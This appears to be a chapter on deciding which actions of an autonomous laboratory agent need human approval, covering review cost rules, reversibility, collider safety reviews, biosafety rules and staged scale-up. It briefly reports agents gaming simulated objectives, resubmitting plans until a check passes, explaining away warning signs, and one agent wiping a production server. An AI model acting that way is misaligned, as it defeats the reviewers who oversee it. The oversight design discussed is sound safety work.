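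Many systems use fewer questions to decide which actions need approval. *PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, suggests human approval for higher-risk commands, such as those that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. If every command of these kinds needed approval, most of the 360 measurements would need it, because most measurements move something. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a safety test for laboratory robots, instead sorts situations into four tiers by level of hazard. The tiers range from harmless operations, which the robot may carry out alone, to high-risk violations, which it must refuse.

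### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule turns the answers into a decision. Let $p$ be the chance that an action does harm if it runs, $H$ the loss if it does, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, and $c$ the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is $pH$. With one, harm gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is $p(1-d)H + c$. A review is worthwhile if

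$$pH > p(1-d)H + c, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p\,d\,H > c.$$

Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of harmful actions and a review costs $50 in staff time and idle equipment. If the action could ruin $1,000 worth of material, a review is worthwhile when the probability of that harm, $p$, is above $50/(0.7 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 7 percent. If it could cause a $10 million fire, the threshold is about 7 in a million.

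If $H$ is below $c/d$, which is about $71 here, a review would cost more than it saved even if harm were certain, so nobody needs to estimate $p$. It therefore makes sense to ask about the worst outcome first. $H$ is lower when the harm can be undone or there is enough time to intervene, and higher when the harm can spread. Novelty affects how well anyone can estimate $p$.

The rule only compares reviewing an action with running it unreviewed, but sometimes the right choice is not to run it at all. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $H$ is $10 million, a $50 review prevents an expected loss of $7,000. An expected loss of $3,000 remains, so the experiment should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. When $d$ is close to zero because no reviewer would recognise the danger, a review wastes money, but the action may still be too dangerous to run.

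### Gated unless known

The rule only works if someone can estimate $p$. By the $3/n$ rule, it would take about 420,000 clean runs to show that the chance of a fire is below 7 in a million. The imaginary laboratory would need almost three years to do that many, even if all 400 of its daily actions were the same. A new reaction has no clean runs. Chemists can still make an educated guess, but estimating the risk of an unprecedented experiment is difficult. A wrong guess does limited damage if the possible loss is $1,000, but if it is $10 million, the decision may depend on whether the true chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, which few people can judge.

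It also fails when $H$ has no agreed limit. One person might put the cost of a pathogen's escape at $10 million, for a local clean-up, and another at $10 trillion, for a pandemic. The threshold for $p$ then falls from 7 in a million to 7 in a trillion, so whoever chooses $H$ in effect decides whether the action needs approval.

A common proposal for such cases is to require approval for every action unless someone has shown that it belongs to a kind that may run freely. Requiring approval unnecessarily costs about $50 and causes some delay, while wrongly letting an action run freely may cost far more than anyone has estimated. The guidance attached to the US laboratory rules similarly advises chemists to assume that any substance of unknown toxicity is toxic, and that a mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)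 applies this principle to AI agents. In its specification for high-risk actions, required evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status never counts as permission.

This default can make an AI worse at its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks any action it can't find a good enough way to recover from. They tried it with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the two models that had done best without the gate mostly did worse with it. The scores don't measure prevented harm, so they show how the gate affects task performance but not its full benefit.

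The laboratory also has to define "known". *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, does this with a set of permitted states,

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0 \text{ for every } i\},$$

where $x$ lists the temperatures, pressures, positions and materials in the laboratory, and each $c_i$ expresses one limit. If the maximum temperature is 80°C, for example, one of the functions is the temperature minus 80. A proposal is within established limits if every function stays at or below zero throughout the run. Separate limits can leave untested combinations. A laboratory may have run a dilute oxidant at 80°C and a strong one at 20°C, but never a strong one at 80°C. A further limit on the combination would solve this, provided that somebody thinks of it.

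*Safe-SDL* would let a system act more independently after a record of successful operations, typically hundreds. But 300 operations without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 percent. With the figures used here, a 1 percent failure rate justifies skipping the review only if the possible loss is below about $7,000. Such a record could justify letting an agent act without review when it might ruin a plate of samples, but not when it might start a fire.

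### Undo, backups and compensation

An action that the laboratory can fully undo rarely needs approval. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of action by how far they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is *reversible*, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is *compensable*, because the agent can cancel it, but only for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is *irreversible*. The scheme follows the "saga" pattern in database theory, which divides a long transaction into steps that each have a compensating step.

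Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner can't undo these harms once the action has run. Better tools or a different order of work can prevent them. For example, a laboratory could hold waste in a closed tank until the test results arrive, or leave the step that uses up a rare sample until last.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup meets only the first condition, and only if it is complete and still readable. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of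 work. Reversing a file deletion, though easy in theory, depends in practice on a good copy existing somewhere the agent can't reach.

Restoring even a perfect backup can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the second writer's work in every trial. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

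They also found that the same action can be reversible in one program but not another. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a richer editor. A laboratory should therefore test an undo procedure with something worthless on its own equipment before relying on it.

Waghmare and Sufi rank actions in five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They put changes of physical state in the second most serious class, where the agent has to ask each time. This may be reasonable for the software tools they studied, but it would gate most of what a laboratory robot does. Using a drop of a common solvent is irreversible, and nobody minds. (They say themselves that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity.)

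Matter is also much harder to restore than data. Cooling a reactor restores its earlier temperature but not its contents. *Safe-SDL* borrows its procedure for running experiments from databases, including a "rollback" after a failed step. The rollback can release the instruments the software has reserved, but it can't unmix two liquids.

### Harm that has no undo

Some releases can be neither undone nor compensated for, such as the release of a living organism that can reproduce. If a laboratory kills 99.9 percent of the bacteria that escaped and the rest find somewhere to grow, ten doublings restore the original number. The clean-up has to kill all of them, and it is very hard to prove that none survived.

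Released gas spreads until nobody can collect it. One litre in a room of 100 cubic metres soon dilutes to 10 parts per million, and the ventilation then carries it outdoors. This makes the room safe again but doesn't help people who have already inhaled the gas.

Disclosed information is just as hard to recover, because deleting a message doesn't erase what its readers remember or have saved. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The same goes for a dangerous recipe that an agent posts online or sends to a supplier. The gate has to come before any such release, because neither a backup nor a quick response can undo it.

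### Estimating whether an action is reversible

The simplest method is for developers to label each type of action. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system with human oversight, the labels are "always", "maybe" and "never" irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the user must approve it. Scrolling down a page is labelled "never", so it runs without approval. Clicking a button can have different effects, so it is labelled "maybe" and a language model decides whether to ask the user.

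Kang and colleagues have a program search for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and how much is lost each time. Suppose cancelling a booking counts as a 30 percent loss. If the listing is otherwise certain, the booking scores $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, which is below the required 0.8, so the gate refuses it. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, because with an average, one fatal step among nine harmless ones could go unnoticed.

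Both methods depend on what people thought to list. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, instead had a system learn reversibility from the order of events. If recordings show a solution turning from clear to brown but never from brown to clear, the change is probably irreversible.

They define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$ as the best achievable chance of returning to $s$ within $K$ steps:

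$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\, P_\pi(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid s, a),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, or way of behaving. This is hard to calculate, so they train a neural network on an easier task. It sees two moments from the same recording in random order and has to say which came first. From its answers they get a score $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$, which is roughly how often the old state appears after the new one when a recording contains both.

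They prove that the score $\bar\phi_\pi$ is at least $\phi_\pi/2$, where $\phi_\pi$ is the chance that the agent ever returns under its present policy. An agent that always returns will therefore score at least 0.5, and a score of 0.05 means that it returns at most 10 percent of the time. A low score is good evidence that this agent won't return, but a high score proves little because the bound doesn't prevent an agent that rarely returns from scoring high.

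A low score also doesn't show that return is impossible, since the agent may never have tried. To account for this, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume the agent takes every action with a probability of at least $\rho$, which gives $\bar\phi_\pi \ge \rho^K\phi_K/2$. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and the way back takes three steps, the score must be below 0.0005 to rule out a guaranteed return. Each further step makes this threshold ten times smaller, so the test soon becomes useless for longer ways back.

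The method worked well in simple simulations. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without spoiling grass by walking on it. Rejecting every action that scored below 0.2 let the agent learn the task without spoiling any grass. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a badly placed box can make a level unsolvable, a penalty for irreversible moves helped an agent solve every level in a set of 1,000.

But the scores in the grass experiment came from recordings of an agent that moved at random and presumably trampled plenty of grass. A laboratory can't collect recordings of explosions this way. The laboratory's sensors may also miss the change that matters. If a reactor heats up and cools down again, a thermometer returns to its first reading, so heating looks reversible even if the contents have decomposed. Plaut and colleagues also note that the method has no formal guarantee on regret.

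In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a learning agent uses a similar classifier to check whether it may already be in a state it can't leave, and asks for help if so. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a short way ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate from the agent's experience and adds an explicit rollback step. This is useful in a simulator, but a laboratory usually has no way to roll back an action.

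### Sorting the 400 actions

For the imaginary laboratory, the five questions might give these answers:

| Actions per day | Worst plausible outcome | Can staff undo it? | Spread | Novelty | Time to intervene | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 routine measurements | lost vial, $30 | yes, by repeating it | none | none | not important | run and log |
| 36 new procedures within limits | ruined plate, $1,000 | partly, by making another | stays in the instrument | new settings, tested limits | minutes | a program checks the limits |
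| 4 new reactions or changes of scale | explosion or toxic gas | no | room or building | high | perhaps seconds | a person approves each one |

The measurements fall below $71, so reviewing them individually would cost more than it could save. If the 36 new procedures each have a 2 percent chance of ruining a plate, a $50 review of each would save an expected $14. Having a person approve the limits once and a program check each procedure against them is cheaper. A person then reviews only the four remaining proposals, which costs $200 a day instead of $20,000 for all 400.

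The laboratory has to sort individual actions, not just types of action. A measurement that uses up the last sample of a cell line risks more than $30, even if the command is the same as for the other 359. Mistakes in the largest group also add up. If the sorting wrongly passes 1 percent of the 360, three or four misjudged actions run every day, about as many as the staff review. It is therefore worth spending some of the money saved on random checks of the "routine" group.

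Actions that seem only to read information deserve particular attention because they can also leak it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of software agents under attack and could identify the harmful action in 29 runs. A gate on actions that change something would have stopped 18 of these. A gate that also treated fetching a web page as a possible leak, once the agent had read data, would have stopped all 29. This broader gate would also have interrupted about 22 percent of the actions in harmless runs, but the simpler gate would have interrupted almost as many. A laboratory measurement could leak information in the same way if it sends its data to an outside service for analysis.

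People may also disagree about the sorting. When one of the two researchers rated 148 software tools with an AI assistant's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft list, and 67 were more severe, probably because the two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions, such as who might see a change. A laboratory should record each decision and the reason for it.

### Sorting without foresight

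This procedure may seem to require knowing the worst outcome of an open-ended system's proposals, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can predict what the system will propose.

Staff sort each proposal after the agent makes it, which is easier than predicting it. To decide whether a proposal is new, they mostly need to check in the laboratory's records whether it has run this procedure before, at this scale and on this equipment. If they can't tell from the records, they hold the action.

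Staff can also often limit the worst outcome without understanding the proposal. A tenth of a millilitre of liquid can release only a limited amount of energy, whatever the agent does with it. If nothing flammable or highly toxic is within reach, an unexpected reaction will probably ruin nothing more than a plate. This is a good reason to keep quantities small when an agent is exploring.

The objection is stronger where the amount of something doesn't indicate how much harm it can do. A single cell can multiply and a short text can spread worldwide, so in a laboratory that handles pathogens or dangerous designs, a small amount is little reason to think an action is safe. Classifying actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a series of steps that each look harmless.

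Records can also mislead. T2's process would have passed any test of familiarity before the batch that exploded. An action that could kill must count as "known" only if someone understands why it is safe, including what happens when a safeguard such as cooling fails.

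## Judging an experiment whose worst outcome is unknown

When an experiment has no track record, the decision to run it depends on whether some mix of theory, measurement and calculation convinces reviewers that the worst will not happen. Physicists have had to argue this way about whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, first over the atomic bomb test of July 1945 and later over two particle colliders. They wrote down much of their reasoning, and critics have had decades to look for mistakes in it.

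### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the fear at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air in turn until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to discuss the problem with the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled that they had concluded more experiments were needed. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability of this happening was very low.

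The burning can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiating X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the Los Alamos physicists assumed that they fused at the highest rate theory allowed and that every fusion was of the most energetic kind. Even at about 35 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind, the calculated energy gain was 60 times too small to sustain the reaction.

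The test, code-named Trinity, went ahead without any experimental data on the reaction. A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. Their "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In October 1945 Teller had already admitted to Enrico Fermi that the first test carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

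The missing measurements came in the early 1950s, from an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees anyway. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. Their calculation is much more reassuring than a statement that the risk is small, because a reader can see how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

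It is less clear how much risk the physicists would have accepted. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the best-known figure to a 1959 magazine feature, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people during the project, so this limit would have permitted about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Bethe rejected the whole idea in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

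In July 1945 Bethe's calculation was untested, so the reasonable question was how likely it was to be wrong, even though he was right about the physics.

### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After some public alarm, the laboratory asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, for a review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* covers three ways the machine might destroy the Earth. It might make a black hole that swallowed ordinary matter. It might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. Or it might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in "strange" quarks, which would convert the matter it touched into more of itself.

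For the second scenario, they relied on cosmic rays, which are fast particles that travel through space. Cosmic rays have already caused about $10^{47}$ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, and RHIC would add about $2\times10^{11}$. If none of the natural collisions has wrecked space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most around $2\times10^{-36}$.

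Strangelets were harder to rule out. One would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted for a while, the collider could make such a lump, and the lump carried a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues gave theoretical reasons why each condition was unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has survived about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron nuclei on its surface.

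The Moon is imperfect evidence, because a strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would probably fly off at high speed with little chance to react with anything, while one made in the collider could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and blow them up, so the observed number of stellar explosions puts a limit on the danger. This works only if strangelets live long enough to reach a star. If they decay on the way but last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, the argument sets no limit and the collider could still be dangerous. Dar and colleagues conceded that someone can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument.

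Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined these escape routes and noticed that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position between versions of their review. In the later version, they acknowledged that strangelets might have properties that made all the empirical limits useless, said that their case rested on theory, and declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent agreed that the problems with the limits did not affect the theory.

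The theoretical arguments weren't perfectly secure either. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions that one of the four reviewers, Frank Wilczek, had used to rule out black holes at colliders of that period. And in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether such disasters were common or rare.

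CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had to answer similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone. They then dealt with the difference in speed, which matters most for black holes, since one made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while one made at the LHC might stay. They argued as follows:

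1. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. Most physicists believe this, though nobody has observed it.
2. If they don't evaporate, most should carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both are still here.
3. If they neither evaporate nor carry a charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would have eaten those stars long ago, and astronomers can see very old ones.

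Each step in the LHC review is needed only if the one before it fails. This makes it considerably stronger than the RHIC review, in which a single odd property of strangelets could remove all the empirical evidence. The LHC review has a different weakness, because four of its five writers worked at CERN.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any such review leaves something out. If experts calculate that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they have found the probability *given that their argument is sound*. Write $f$ for the chance that the argument is flawed. The number that matters is the overall risk,

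$$p=(1-f)\,p_{\text{sound}}+f\,p_{\text{flawed}},$$

where $p_{\text{sound}}$ is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the review, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ is the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose the review gives one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk if it does is 1 in 10,000. Then

$$p=0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-4}\approx 1.01\times 10^{-7},$$

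or about 1 in 10 million. This is a hundred times the figure in the review, and 99 percent of it comes from the second term. If the experts spent another year improving their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The same applies with greater force to the figure that *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes to Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Nobody has a record of being right that could support so much confidence.

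Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The *theory* may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its heat before anyone knew about radioactivity. The theory may be right but the *model* too narrow, as with the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Or the *calculation* may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

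### What if the numbers are guesses?

Nobody knows either of the two new numbers, though there is some evidence on the first. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but an argument can also be badly wrong without being retracted.

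For the second number, the risk if the argument is flawed, there is almost nothing to go on. The total depends on it heavily, as a few combinations show for a review that gives one in a billion:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
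| 1 in 100 | 1 in 90 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of about 90,000, so 1 in 10 million should be treated as an illustration, not a measurement. One in a billion is also a guess. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the one-in-a-billion estimate is roughly right only if the risk given a flaw is at most one in a million, which needs its own argument.

A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, so an experiment may still be safe when the proof fails. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the assumptions that would defeat the cosmic-ray limits don't make dangerous strangelets more likely. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap they had found, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit of two in a billion. The risk from the colliders would therefore plausibly be tiny even if any particular argument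 failed. In the Castle Bravo test, by contrast, the physicists were setting off an explosion on purpose, and an error in the model led more or less directly to harm.

Ord and colleagues also argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They then apply their argument to itself by allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and a review's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10 percent chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right. The average risk is still about one in 10 million.

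The formula is most useful for deciding what to do next. A second argument helps if it would survive the failure of the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. If one flaw in ten would invalidate both, because they share a theory or the same person wrote them, both fail about one time in 10,000, which removes most of the benefit. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, a "red" team that tries to break the argument, and a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively.

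### When the proposal comes from an AI

Some of the world's best physicists reviewed collider safety for years, and colliders are only one type of experiment. A self-driving laboratory needs safety arguments much faster. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero, which would make physical testing the bottleneck. Careful review would presumably become a bottleneck too.

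Of the imaginary laboratory's 400 actions a day, four could cause an explosion or release toxic gas. That makes 1,460 a year, each with its own safety argument. If 1 in 1,000 of those arguments has a serious flaw, the laboratory acts on a flawed one about three times every two years. If each flawed case carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal accident, the chance of such an accident is about 1 in 7,000 per year. A manager might accept that risk for an explosion in one building, but it would be far too high for the escape of a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

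An AI's proposals may also be worse than a random sample. King observes that nature doesn't try to deceive an experimenter, but a search program can mislead reviewers even without any intent to deceive. Suppose a check wrongly passes a dangerous plan 1 time in 100, and the agent may revise and resubmit the plan 50 times. If the errors are independent, the chance that some version gets through is about 40 percent. Reviewers should therefore see how many earlier versions failed, and why.

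Letting the agent write the only safety argument would also be a mistake. If it wrongly treats two reagents as harmless together, that error will affect both the experiment and the case for running it. A chemist who works from the list of materials, without first reading the agent's reasoning, has a better chance of catching the error. This takes more work than checking the agent's logic line by line, so it makes sense only for the few proposals that could kill someone.

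The most valuable evidence in the collider reviews was that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. A laboratory can likewise ask whether its experiment has already happened many times, in nature or by human hands. The answer may be yes for a common reaction under unusual lighting, but it is no for a molecule or organism that has never existed. The difference between fast and slow black holes shows that a precedent must be similar in the respect that makes the experiment dangerous.

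### Rules that already bind experimenters

The physicists largely reviewed themselves, but biologists went further and set up a system of prior approval. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait because no existing containment was good enough.

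The agreement had no legal force, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned it into guidelines in 1976, and institutions that take NIH money for such research have to follow them. Each institution needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The committee has to approve the riskier kinds of experiment before they start. For some less risky experiments, the scientist only has to notify the committee when the work begins, and others are exempt. A self-driving laboratory needs the same kind of sorting, with the cut-offs written down in advance.

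Stricter rules apply to research that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and they have been changing. A 2024 US policy covered experiments on listed pathogens and toxins if someone could "reasonably anticipate" certain dangerous results. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, the president ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. A laboratory planning such work in 2026 has to start by asking its funder which rules apply, because it can no longer rely on the 2024 policy to answer that.

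DNA suppliers are a further gate, since many of them compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening began as voluntary. A 2024 US framework then required federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen, and the May 2025 order called for revising that framework too.

Whether these rules apply depends on the material, the expected result and the institution, not on whether a person or a program thought of the experiment. The NIH guidelines make the *principal investigator*, the scientist in charge of the project, responsible for training the staff, following the approved plan and reporting accidents. A program can't take on those duties, so an investigator who lets an agent choose experiments remains answerable for them.

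The rules still fit such experiments badly. A committee approves a written description of the work. If the description is narrow, an open-ended agent will soon propose work outside it, and each such proposal needs a new approval. If it is broad enough to avoid this, the committee has approved experiments that no member has imagined. The phrase "reasonably anticipate" is also hard to apply, since an investigator may honestly anticipate nothing about a proposal that nobody could have predicted. The sensible reading is that the duty arises again whenever the agent proposes something new. DNA screening may also pass a new sequence that resembles nothing on the list, and an agent that orders through a respected laboratory's account benefits from the laboratory's reputation.

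Ordinary chemistry has looser rules, most of them local. Kent State University requires the principal investigator to approve new operations with pressurised or very exothermic (heat-releasing) reactions, any operation left unattended, and any significant deviation from an approved protocol. An agent running overnight with nobody present would therefore need approval whatever it was making. The university also requires a new decision on whether to continue when safety equipment fails or a procedure gives unexpected and potentially hazardous results. But the investigator decides what counts as a "significant" deviation. This allows for common sense when a human student runs the experiment, but an agent needs a numerical limit.

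### Starting small

In *staged execution*, a laboratory begins with a simulation, then runs the experiment on a very small scale, and then on larger ones, deciding before each step whether to proceed. Each stage should be small enough that the laboratory could survive the worst plausible result.

A simulation is cheap and can't hurt anyone, but it is only as good as its model. Tomašev and colleagues say that simulations should serve as filters and can't replace real experiments. They add that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding unintended ways to score well without meeting the true objective. A bad result in simulation is therefore a good reason to stop, while a good result justifies no more than a tiny physical trial. (Simulation can also check single commands, which is a separate use.)

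A tiny trial is also a limited guide to what happens at a larger scale, and heat is the classic example. Volume grows faster than cooling surface, so in a vessel ten times as wide, each square centimetre of wall must carry away ten times as much heat.

The effect is worse than this suggests, because warm reactions go faster. Take a cube-shaped vessel with sides of 10 centimetres, cooled on all faces. Suppose that the reaction, at the coolant's temperature, gives off just enough heat to hold the liquid 1 degree above the coolant, and that it speeds up twofold for every 10 degrees of warming, a common rule of thumb. For a vessel $s$ times as long, heat production is proportional to $s^3\,2^{\Delta T/10}$ and heat loss to $s^2\,\Delta T$, where $\Delta T$ is the number of degrees above the coolant. The temperature settles where the two are equal:

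$$\Delta T = s\cdot 2^{\Delta T/10}.$$

| Side of the vessel | Volume | Liquid settles above the coolant by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 litre | 1.1 degrees |
| 20 cm | 8 litres | 2.4 degrees |
| 40 cm | 64 litres | 6.1 degrees |
| 50 cm | 125 litres | 10 degrees |
| 60 cm | 216 litres | it never settles |

At 60 centimetres the equation has no solution. The reaction produces heat faster than the walls can remove it at every temperature, so the liquid keeps getting hotter until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails. In a real reactor, stirring, cooling coils and the depletion of reagents move the limit but don't remove it. After four successful runs, the last with 125 litres, someone who had recorded only that nothing went wrong would see no sign of trouble.

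The temperatures do contain a hint. If the warming had grown in proportion to the length, the 40-centimetre vessel would have settled at 4.3 degrees above the coolant, but it settled at 6.1. At 50 centimetres the gap is much larger, 5.4 degrees against 10. So before each stage, someone should write down the expected measurements and how large a difference would stop the series. The agent can make the prediction, but a person or a separate program should control the threshold, because an agent trying to continue the series could explain the difference away. For reviews of rare disasters, Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether the theory also correctly predicts the smaller and more common accidents.

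Small steps also help. Going from 64 litres to 125 reveals a problem that would cause an accident in a jump from 1 litre to 1,000. Better still, chemists can measure how fast the reaction speeds up as it warms in the one-litre vessel, and use that to calculate the limit. This tells them far more about the large run than the fact that the small one didn't explode.

Some harms can't be tested on a small scale. The Los Alamos physicists couldn't use a smaller atmosphere to test whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the real one, and a single escaped cell can be enough to start an outbreak. The scientists at Asilomar therefore varied the containment as well as the amount. They recommended using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. A laboratory could let an agent work first with a harmless relative of a pathogen, or with a strain that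 can't reproduce, and decide separately about each step towards the real one. If even the first step could start a pandemic, working in stages offers no protection, and the laboratory should not take that step on the basis of a single argument, especially one written by the agent proposing the experiment.

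## Restricting what the agent can reach

Safety arguments can be wrong, and an agent can lose its instructions, as the email agent did. A laboratory therefore also needs restrictions that hold whatever the agent decides. The simplest is to leave dangerous equipment disconnected from the agent's computer. Without a cable or network link to a furnace, for example, the agent can't turn it on.

The agent needs some equipment to do any experiments at all, so most laboratories combine this with other restrictions:

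| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | any direct use of the equipment | people following the agent's bad advice | anyone who can plug it in |
| Permission for named tools only | every other command | harmful uses of the permitted tools | the administrator of the tools |
| Caps on quantity, spending and rate | large or fast losses | small harms that add up, and harm that needs little material | whoever manages the dispenser, account or controller |
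| Isolated computing environment | damage to other files and, if the network is off, leaks | anything the agent does through its instruments | the system administrator |
| Physical interlock | one particular dangerous condition | hazards that its designers did not consider | someone with access to the device |

### Tools, caps and interlocks

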